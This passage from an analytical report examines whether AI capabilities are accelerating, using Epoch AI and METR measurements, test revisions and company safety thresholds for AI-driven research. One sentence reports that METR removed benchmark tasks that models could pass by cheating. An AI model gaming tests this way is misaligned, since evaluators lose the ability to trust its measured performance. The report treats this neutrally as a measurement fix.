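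Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) put the finding to a stricter test. It compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine learning test. It fitted each shape to the early part of a series, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more AI model to the fitted data and repeated the process. A very flexible curve can fit old data closely, but it scores well on this test only if it also predicts well.

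Three of the four measures had accelerated. Overall, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described those three best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other accelerating trends predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not give a precise growth rate.

This split also makes the April 2024 date less puzzling. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break, so reasoning models could have caused the change only if the two-line fit dated it slightly too early. Epoch AI also notes that companies began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute within the same few months, which makes it hard to separate the causes.

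A single straight line gave the best predictions on WeirdML V2. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not concentrated on these conditions in training. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to rule out a change of slope.

More frequent releases can also create an apparent acceleration. If companies start releasing a model every month instead of every four months, the recent part of the series has more points and more influence on the fit. Epoch AI checked for this by filling in a value for every day between releases, and its main conclusions did not change.

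### How soon a change becomes visible

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test whether the method behind the ECI could detect the kind of acceleration that might follow if AI automated AI research. They found that it could detect rapid accelerations, but small ones are harder to detect. They estimate the normal rate of progress at 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67, so a lasting speed-up of 20 percent would still leave the rate inside that interval.

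A rough formula shows what the delay depends on. Suppose the old trend is known exactly, m new leading models appear each year, each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, and the slope changes by Δ points a year. The time in years until the extra rise is z times its own standard error is about

T = (3z²σ² / (mΔ²))^(1/3)

With six leading models a year and z set at 3, a strict standard that makes some allowance for the unknown date, the delays are:

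| Change in points a year | Delay with an error of 2 points | Delay with an error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11.2 (40% faster) | 14 months | 23 months |
| 8 to 15 | 9 months | 14 months |
| 15 to 30 | 5 months | 8 months |

Even then, the chance of detecting the change is only about 50%. Real delays are longer because nobody knows the old trend exactly. Doubling the number of models released each year would shorten the delay by only a fifth.

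In practice, the delays have been about this long or longer. Epoch AI's analysis of the April 2024 break included models released as late as December 2025, 20 months after the break. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* looked at Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later. Todd thought they might be the start of an acceleration driven by Anthropic, but that it was "too early to tell". METR later dated that acceleration to October 2025.

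### Anthropic since October 2025

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Its main public evidence is that the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. That range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval doesn't include uncertainty about the method of analysis, and other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

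The choice of models matters as much as the method. The acceleration falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

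METR also had scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these scores rule out a single jump when Mythos Preview arrived with no other change in the rate. The public models alone are consistent with that explanation. Adding the latest of the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

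The trend could still have both jumped and changed slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with a large jump at Mythos Preview and got a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change by ten weeks, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. Both ratios are inside METR's interval. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, slopes of 1.63 and 1.9 times that rate would differ by only about 4 points after a year, so a few more models may not settle the dispute.

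Mythos models are larger than Opus models, which makes a one-time jump plausible. But when dprkay left out the Mythos models, the remaining ones rose even faster, by 34.8 points a year compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos family. This can't continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are catching up because Anthropic has been using Mythos to train them. If so, the fast rise of the Opus models is partly temporary, and extending their trend line into 2027 would give too high a forecast.

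dprkay ends up fairly close to METR, with progress now about twice as fast as before but only about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026. That would mean the slope is still increasing, which neither a single break nor a single jump describes.

### What caused it

A break in a trend does not show what caused it. METR attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, this estimate implies that it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

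Outsiders can't check the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for it. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution, and some estimated speed-ups of as much as 12 times in an internal poll in October. METR gave these estimates little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long, EconoTimes reports.

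Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the high poll answers more seriously. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She reasons backwards from the doubling. Capabilities depend on training compute and on better methods, and the growth of compute did not speed up, so improvement in methods must have become about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in methods is the square root of the speed-up in labour:

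speed-up in labour = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 because each further improvement is harder to find. The agreement with the poll is weak evidence, since the calculation assumes that AI caused the acceleration. The calculation is also sensitive to the weight given to labour. If that weight were one third instead of one half, the required speed-up would be the cube of the acceleration, or 8 to 27 times.

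Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that some of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than from more research effort. If AI did not contribute much to the speed-up, ordinary research must have become more productive.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024), develops that alternative. When each company's models have their own trend, the 2024 break turns out to be mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's rate hardly changed then and roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as it did originally. People explain OpenAI's doubling by reinforcement learning for reasoning, since agents in 2024 were too weak to help much with research. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't have the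 same cause, arriving a year later.

This would help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 with all developers included, because OpenAI's models were already on their faster trend for most of the earlier period. It also fits METR's view of late 2025. However, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its trend changed, so the explanation holds only if large-scale reinforcement learning arrived well after reasoning did. It does less to explain why progress stayed fast through October 2026, which METR mainly attributes to AI.

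### Can checkable tasks show a general acceleration?

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and companies can train on similar problems. Because all three accelerated, the change is unlikely to come from one badly designed test, but this doesn't show that AI sped up at everything. If the rate of progress doubled on checkable tasks and stayed the same elsewhere, an index with 90% of its weight on checkable tasks would rise 1.9 times as fast as before, and one with 50% would rise 1.5 times as fast.

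OpenAI's pretraining loss is a useful comparison because measuring it doesn't involve grading tasks. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss, or log-perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can't be the direct cause of the faster fall, since pretraining comes before it.

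In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model from around March 2026. If so, the steep section of the trend is partly delayed progress from the flat one. gw considers this the default explanation. If it is right, the decline in loss will slow once OpenAI has caught up, so the loss of OpenAI's next few models should help to test it.

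Loss also doesn't measure general ability. OpenAI calculated it on text from its own code, so it may reveal little about how well a model can judge an argument or plan a project. Nobody knows how much practical ability a given fall in loss provides, so a sevenfold change in its slope doesn't mean usefulness grew seven times as fast.

Data from real work would be the best check, but the series are still too short. OpenAI's success rates for tasks without human help cover March to October 2026. Comparing those two months gives one rate of improvement, and detecting a change in the rate requires at least two. METR's tests of judgement have the same limitation. For now, there is strong evidence of an acceleration in well-specified technical work, but little evidence of one in other work.

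### Deciding the rule in advance

Analysts who choose the models, the shape and the date after seeing the data can usually find a version that supports what they already believe. A regulator can prevent much of this by publishing the test before the results arrive. Epoch AI did something similar when it chose six months as its main forecasting period in advance. A rule for declaring a change of slope could require that:

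1. The analysis uses a named version of the index and a fixed definition of which models count, including whether unreleased models do.
2. Two connected lines predict the following six months better than one line, and better than a line with a single jump.
3. Simulated series without a break produce an equally large improvement less than 1 percent of the time, after the same search for the best date.
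4. At least five leading models came out after the break, and removing any one of them does not reverse the result.
5. A series that does not depend on automatically scored tasks has also sped up.

The fifth condition is the hardest to meet today. If it is not met, a regulator could still declare an acceleration in programming and mathematics, which may be enough if the concern is hacking or automated AI research. Jumps, which the second condition compares with a change of trend, also matter, because a sudden rise in ability can be dangerous even if progress then returns to its old rate. A regulator should record a jump as a separate kind of event because it supports a different forecast.

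The rule also has to specify how often the regulator runs the test, because the chance of a false alarm grows with each repeated test. The simulations should therefore cover the whole schedule of tests, not just one test.

Finally, as with a threshold on a level, the rule must specify which part of the interval counts. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 for one indicator, using figures from the private version of the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

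## What happens when a test saturates or its method changes

A measured trend can also change because the measurement method changes. METR has revised its time horizon series several times and published many figures from before and after, so outsiders can see how much the revisions changed the results.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | First version, with 170 tasks | Doubling time of about seven months since 2019 |
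| January 2026 | Version 1.1, with 228 tasks and new test software | Doubling time since 2023 falls from 165 to 131 days |
| March 2026 | Correction of an error in fitting the curve | Recent models' 50 percent horizons fall by up to 20 percent |
| May 2026 | First result for Claude Mythos Preview | METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable |
| November 2026 | Much longer tasks, and open-ended tasks that people score | Reported doubling time of about 3.6 months |

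### More tasks and new software

For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that models could easily pass by cheating. Only 102 of the 228 tasks were unchanged. METR also switched from Vivaria, the test software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from AISI.

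METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models in the series. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some models had been so far behind the leaders when they came out that new figures were unlikely to affect the trend. METR's comparison lists seven models with both an old and a new horizon:

| Model | Old version (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
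|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

A law with a three-hour threshold would have exempted GPT-5 in December 2025 and covered it a month later, although OpenAI had not changed the model.

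The estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend line became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell 21 percent, from 165 days to 131. The growth rate is inversely proportional to the doubling time, so it rose by a factor of 165/131 = 1.26, or 26 percent. Horizons now appeared to grow 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. METR describes progress as 20 percent more rapid under the new version, which is closer to the 21 percent fall in doubling time than to the 26 percent rise in growth rate.

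The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, which METR calculated by combining its new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. From GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, the horizon rose by 13.1 doublings in the old version and 13.2 in the new one, a difference of about 1 percent. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, it rose by 5.7 doublings in the old version and 6.5 in the new one, a difference of 13 percent. A long series can therefore look stable through a revision that greatly changes its recent part, which is usually the part regulators care about.

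Most of the new horizons were inside the old confidence intervals. METR points out that this is weak reassurance, because those intervals allow for the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the old tasks carried over in some form. METR thinks the new set has a slightly different mix of difficulty because METR had no strict rule for choosing tasks. It considers the new set better and accepts the change in what the series measures.

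### Separating the software from the tasks

When the Census Bureau reworded its question about AI, the new wording was the obvious cause of the jump. METR had changed both its tasks and its software, so the new horizons alone couldn't show which change was responsible. It therefore ran five models on the old tasks in both systems:

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
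| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

The tasks were identical, so any difference comes from the software or from luck in individual attempts. The average change is about −6 percent, which can't explain why the estimates for most newer models rose in January. But when METR compared success rates task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts happened to suit them.

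METR also ran three models on the new tasks in both systems. For o3, this gives all four combinations:

| o3's horizon | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Inspect | 78 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon by 23 percent on Vivaria, the old software, and by 53 percent on Inspect, the new software. Switching to Inspect lowered the horizon by 17 percent on the old tasks but raised it by 3 percent on the new ones. Both comparisons support METR's conclusion that the tasks mattered more, but we can't calculate their exact share of the change from these figures. If METR had tested only the old tasks in both systems, it might have wrongly expected Inspect to lower o3's result in version 1.1 too.

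This kind of comparison is a small parallel run, in which evaluators use the old and new methods side by side and measure the difference. It has to happen while the models are still available. METR tested o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software just before the models became unavailable. Nobody outside the company that owns them can now repeat those tests on Inspect, the new software.

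### An error in the curve

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the logistic curve. The calculation should have looked only for the curve that best matched a model's successes and failures. Instead, it maximised

10 × (fit to the results) − β²

where β is the slope of the curve. Statisticians call such a penalty regularisation and use it to stop a formula from following noise too closely. Here it made every curve slightly too flat, which affected weak and strong models in opposite ways, as METR explains.

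Suppose the results clearly show that a strong model succeeds at 80 percent of three-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, its 50 percent horizon is 12 hours. If the penalty reduces the slope to 0.9, the success curve falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the horizon becomes 14 hours. A weak model that succeeds at 20 percent of 16-minute tasks has a horizon of 4 minutes with a slope of 1, but about 3.4 minutes with a slope of 0.9, because the flatter curve reaches 50 percent only at shorter tasks. The error makes the strong model look stronger and the weak one weaker, which in this example adds about 6 percent to the number of doublings between their horizons.

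The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.5's published horizon was 289 minutes in the first version, 320 in January and 293 after the correction. The January doubling times of 165 and 131 days both include the error, so they are still useful for comparing the two versions, but not as current estimates.

Under a rule with a 13-hour threshold, Opus 4.6 would have been covered at its first estimate of about 14.5 hours but exempt at the corrected 12. A rule should state in advance whether a correction applies to past decisions. Cancelling a fine because of a correction seems fair, but it makes less sense to cancel a safety assessment that has already begun, since it costs little to finish and the corrected figure is still close to the threshold.

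### Reaching the ceiling

Version 1.1 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, little more than three months after introducing the new collection, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with the warning about measurements above 16 hours.

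The limit is well below the longest task, which takes people up to 30 hours, because fitting the curve also requires tasks that the model usually fails. With a slope of 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon should solve 35 percent of 30-hour tasks, and a model with a 60-hour horizon should solve 67 percent. The second model would usually complete even the hardest tasks, so METR could estimate its 50 percent point only by extending the curve beyond the data.

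In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40. By May, METR's tasks could no longer distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 40-hour one. Anyone who wants to judge the forecast now has to use the new tasks from November and decide whether they measure the same thing as the old ones.

METR also added no models to the chart between Mythos Preview and its November update, according to Fithian and Nguyen. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have grown about 3.4-fold during that gap. The page didn't have figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models.

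A measure can also stop working without saturating. METR ran a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up experienced software developers, and found that early 2025 models slowed them down. In the follow-up, some developers refused to take part or left out tasks that they expected AI to speed up, so METR acknowledges that the raw results probably understate the speedup. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task is no longer a good measure of their productivity. Harder tasks wouldn't solve either problem, and METR is changing the study's design.

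### Linking an old scale to a new one

Linking means putting results from two versions of a test on one scale, usually through models tested on both. The simplest link multiplies every old result by the ratio of one reference model's new result to its old one. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 to 320 minutes, a factor of 1.11. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an old horizon of 122 minutes and no new one in METR's January comparison, so this link would give it 122 × 1.11 = 135 minutes.

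With several reference models, an analyst can take the geometric mean of their factors. But METR's older models fell while its newer ones rose, so a single factor fits poorly. An alternative is to let the scale stretch, by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the old and new horizons. For the seven models, this gives

new horizon = 0.346 × (old horizon)^1.26

with both horizons in minutes. One doubling on the old scale is then 1.26 doublings on the new one, which matches the 26 percent rise in the growth rate.

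The choice of reference models makes a large difference, both for Sonnet 4.5 and for a legal threshold of three hours that a regulator wants to carry over to the new version:

| Reference models | Factor | Sonnet 4.5 | Three-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions of GPT-4 | 0.52 | 64 minutes | 94 minutes |
| All seven, one factor | 0.96 | 117 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Opus 4.5 only | 1.11 | 135 minutes | 199 minutes |
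| Five models from 2025 | 1.23 | 150 minutes | 221 minutes |
| All seven, with stretching | Varies | 148 minutes | 241 minutes |
| GPT-5 only | 1.55 | 189 minutes | 279 minutes |

GPT-5's new time horizon is 214 minutes, so it would be covered under the first three links and exempt under the others. A company would argue for whichever link exempted its model, so the regulator should choose the linking method before seeing the new results.

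For this threshold, I would not be comfortable with either link that uses only one model.

One model's result can change a lot by chance, and the two GPT-4 versions have horizons too far from the three-hour threshold to be much use. The five models from 2025 have old horizons of 56 to 289 minutes, on both sides of the threshold, and using them gives a result similar to that from the stretched scale.

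The two methods disagree at longer horizons. A 20-hour threshold would become about 24.5 hours with the factor from the five recent models, but 44 hours with stretching. No model in the comparison had a horizon above five and a half hours, so the data can't show which is right. The calculated horizon of 26.7 hours that Naam compares with companies' internal figures has the same weakness, because it extrapolates the relationship between ECI scores and time horizons beyond the range where METR's tasks gave reliable results.

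### Joining the November tasks to the old ones

When the tasks change, time horizons have an advantage over an index like the ECI because every task has a length in human hours. An evaluator can combine old and new tasks and fit a single curve to each model's results, without using reference models to link the two sets. This works only if the lengths are comparable across both sets, which is doubtful when the long tasks' times are mostly estimates.

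Models that take both sets provide a check if their abilities are in the right range. With a slope of 1, a model with a one-hour horizon should solve about 2 percent of 40-hour tasks, so its results provide almost no information about how hard those tasks are. A model with a 12-hour horizon should solve 23 percent of them and 86 percent of two-hour tasks, so its results are informative about both. A much stronger model would solve nearly all the old tasks. The most useful models for linking the tests are therefore those released shortly before the old test saturated, and evaluators need to run them on the new tasks before their developers withdraw them.

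In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The longer doubling time doesn't mean progress slowed, because between the two dates METR corrected its curve, which lowered its estimates for the newest models most, and added new models and much longer tasks. To separate these effects, a regulator would need the November doubling time recalculated with only the old tasks, and again with only the models tested on both the old and new tasks.

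### Ways to deal with saturation

Evaluators have several ways to keep a series going, and they differ in what kind of trigger they can support:

| Remedy | Trigger on a level | Trigger on a rate | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | Yes | Yes, after linking | Slow and expensive to time |
| Expert-estimated times | Roughly | Only if any bias is the same at all lengths | Errors that nobody can see |
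| Open-ended scores | Yes, if graders keep the same standard | Rarely | No natural unit |
| Lower bounds | Only up to the bound | No | Progress above the bound is invisible |
| Scheduled replacement | Yes | Yes, after linking | Linking errors build up |

Adding longer tasks is the most direct solution, but if the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, tasks ten times as long would keep the test useful for only one more year. Raising METR's limit from 16 hours to 160 would also mean timing people on tasks that take a month of full-time work. Four people attempting each of 30 such tasks could spend 19,200 hours, more than seven times the human time in METR's 2025 study.

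Estimating how long people take on the tasks is much cheaper than timing them. According to Fithian and Nguyen, 29 percent of the human times in version 1.1 were already experts' estimates. In its January update, METR more than doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours, but the number of those with measured times fell from six to five. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the point estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval doesn't account for errors in the human times, so part of the apparent gain in precision may not be real.

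By METR's noise estimates, the average time of four successful attempts is within a factor of about 1.7 of a task's true length in 80 percent of cases, while an expert's estimate is within a factor of about four. A compromise is to time people on a random sample of the long tasks and check whether the experts' estimates are too high or too low overall. With one successful attempt per task, a sample of ten tasks would reliably detect only a bias larger than a factor of about 2.2, and a sample of 40 would detect a bias of a factor of about 1.5.

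Open-ended tasks, such as designing a new evaluation, are harder to saturate because the answers can always be better. But graders' standards may rise as they get used to better work, and a real improvement would then look like no change. To check for this, evaluators could mix some old answers in with the new ones each year without telling the graders. If the old answers got lower marks than before, the graders would have become stricter.

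When a model has outgrown the test, the most honest option is to report a lower bound. "At least 16 hours" is enough to apply a rule with a 10-hour threshold, though the regulator still has to consider the confidence interval, whose lower end may be well below 16. A lower bound is useless for measuring growth, because a model with a true horizon of 18 hours and a successor with one of 60 would get the same entry. A rule could treat any model that exceeds the test's limit as having crossed every higher threshold until someone measures it properly. Companies would then have a reason to support better tests, rather than benefit from tests that can no longer measure their models.

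Replacing some of the tasks on a schedule spreads the disruption over time. An evaluator might replace a quarter of them every year, run several models on both versions, and publish the link between old and new scores with the new results. Small errors in these links still build up. If each link has an independent random error of 10 percent, the total error after nine links is about 30 percent. If every replacement makes time horizons 5 percent too long, they will be about 55 percent too long after nine replacements.

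A yearly schedule also requires new tasks to be far beyond the best model when the evaluator introduces them, because the horizon rises tenfold in a year at the November growth rate. METR's January tasks would not have been hard enough even when they were introduced. It would be safer to begin each replacement when the best model reaches a stated success rate on the longest tasks, or on the yearly date if it has not reached that rate by then.

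Whatever the schedule, the evaluator needs reference models that will still be available years later. Open-weight models are the obvious choice because the evaluator can keep a copy that no company can withdraw. The evaluator should also store the test software, because the models need a working scaffold, which METR would have had to rebuild for GPT-2. Each reference model is useful only over a limited range of difficulty, so the evaluator would have to add a stronger one every year or so.

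## Tying a rule to a rate of progress

Scores from different years are hard to compare, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set a threshold for the pace of AI progress in their safety policies. These policies describe the precautions a company will take once its AI reaches certain abilities.

### What the companies have promised

Anterola and colleagues compared the three thresholds in July 2026. Anthropic has since changed its threshold slightly, and the table gives the version in use in November.

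| Company | Required speed-up | Compared with | Duration | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Twice as fast | The pace expected without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace seen without it | Two years' progress in one | Automation plausibly explains a substantial part |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Five times as fast | 2024 | "Several months" | A model causes the speed-up |
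| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Not stated | Use of the model leads to the speed-up |

In February 2026, Anthropic's baseline was the rate of progress from 2018 to 2024. By the end of April, the company had replaced this with the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI, which nobody can observe. The comparison with the fastest sustained pace comes from *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). If progress has to be twice as fast as both baselines, only the higher one affects whether the condition is met.

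Anthropic (2026) also clarified in April that the doubling refers to AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In its example, training compute and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. A year at double the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. If compute still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years. Researchers could therefore become much more productive without the company reaching its threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that figure doesn't measure whether capabilities are improving twice as fast.

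OpenAI's example is a "generational" improvement, like the step from its o1 model to o3, completed in four weeks. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generation or "several months" and gives no way to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. It suggests that OpenAI commit to a measure such as the growth of METR's time horizon. METR originally put the doubling time at about seven months, so growth five times as fast would mean a doubling every six weeks. The 3.6 months that METR reported in November is 1.9 times as fast as the original trend. The ratio would be lower against OpenAI's 2024 baseline, because growth had already sped up by then.

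### Anthropic's decision in November

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold. Two weeks earlier, as Zinner recounts, it had warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week after that warning it added that this had already happened. Anthropic based the November decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, it had assessed its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as not meeting the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

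The two statements are compatible because the policy applies when Anthropic either observes a doubling or expects one. Including expectations lets the company act earlier, since the research behind a higher benchmark score is finished before the score appears. But outsiders can't check the expectation, because Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted the forecasts that METR saw.

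People disagreed even about past progress. METR thought Anthropic's July models might have crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Mowshowitz reports that Cotra concluded from METR's October assessment that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic also plans more security research and more systematic tests of its models' goals, but it is not obliged to slow down. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not commit to following on its own. In the November filing, the company was still "evaluating the implications" of its decision.

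### Five times the baseline for three months

Anterola and colleagues wanted a common threshold that an auditor could calculate and that all three companies had, in effect, already accepted. Under their proposal, a company crosses it when a model makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. In practice, an auditor would compare two of the company's leading models:

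(new score − old score) / years between releases ≥ 5 × baseline

The scores come from an index such as the ECI, and the baseline is a slope in points per year. If the company's previous best model is less than three months old, the auditor uses an earlier one.

The proposal compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds by the extra progress each requires. Anthropic's threshold is progress at twice the baseline for a year, which produces (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year of normal progress. OpenAI's is progress at five times the baseline for "several months", which produces (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 extra year if it lasts three months. The thresholds are therefore equal only if "several months" means three and both companies use the same baseline. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's.

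Anterola and colleagues tried the formula on Claude Mythos Preview, using scores they read from a chart of Anthropic's version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. Opus 4.6 was only two months older, so they compared Mythos with Opus 4.5, which had scored 145 when Anthropic released it 134 days earlier:

(161 − 145) / 134 × 365 = 43.6 points a year

For the baseline, they used the rise from Claude 3 Opus, at 122, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 138, over 357 days:

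(138 − 122) / 357 × 365 = 16.4 points a year

The ratio is 2.66, well below 5. Ignoring the three-month minimum and comparing Mythos with Opus 4.6 gives 3.29, which is also too low.

The result looks more serious when measured in points. Anthropic gained 16 points in those 134 days, 10 more than the 6 expected at the baseline rate. A doubled rate would produce 16.4 extra points over a year. Anthropic therefore gained 61 percent of those extra points in 37 percent of a year, without coming close to the common threshold.

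| Speed relative to baseline | Time to gain 16.4 extra points | Crosses the common threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | No |
| 2.66 times | 7.2 months | No |
| 4 times | 4 months | No |
| 5 times | 3 months | Yes |

A company could improve at 4.9 times the baseline for years without crossing the threshold. Anterola and colleagues intend the threshold as a minimum that every company should be willing to accept, so they chose the least demanding of the companies' promises. A regulator who cares about how much extra progress society must absorb could instead limit points above trend. A company at any of the four speeds in the table would then reach the limit, sooner at the faster speeds.

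The high multiple does protect against noise. Under reasonable assumptions, a fivefold speed-up lasting several months would exceed the index's measurement error, although the LessWrong essay suggests that it may not. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 4 points, a company progressing at the baseline rate would appear to reach five times that rate in only about 0.2 percent of three-month comparisons. A company that actually sped up sixfold would be missed in nearly a quarter of them.

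### Choosing the baseline

A baseline drawn from two models depends heavily on both scores. If each were wrong by 2 points in opposite directions, the ratio for Mythos could be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.6. Anterola and colleagues recommend fitting a line to all of a company's leading models, which would be more reliable than the shortcut in their example.

The choice of baseline period can matter even more, and could decide whether a company crosses the threshold. They would accept a baseline from either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. Before April 2024, the highest score on Epoch AI's version of the index rose by about 8 points a year. With that baseline, the ratio for Mythos would be 5.4 and Anthropic would have crossed the threshold. This is only an illustration, because the two versions of the index have different scales.

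The measured acceleration also depends on which model the trend line starts from. If Anthropic's models had kept improving at the baseline rate after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they would have reached about 150 points by the release of Opus 4.5, which scored 145. Part of the later rise was therefore a return to the old trend. Mythos was 10 points above a line starting at Opus 4.5, but only about 5 points above the original baseline extended to April 2026.

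Whichever years the regulator chooses, the baseline has to stay fixed. Suppose the rate of progress grows by half every year:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained | 16 | 24 | 36 | 54 | 81 |
| Compared with the previous year | – | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Compared with year 1 | 1 | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 3.4 times | 5.1 times |

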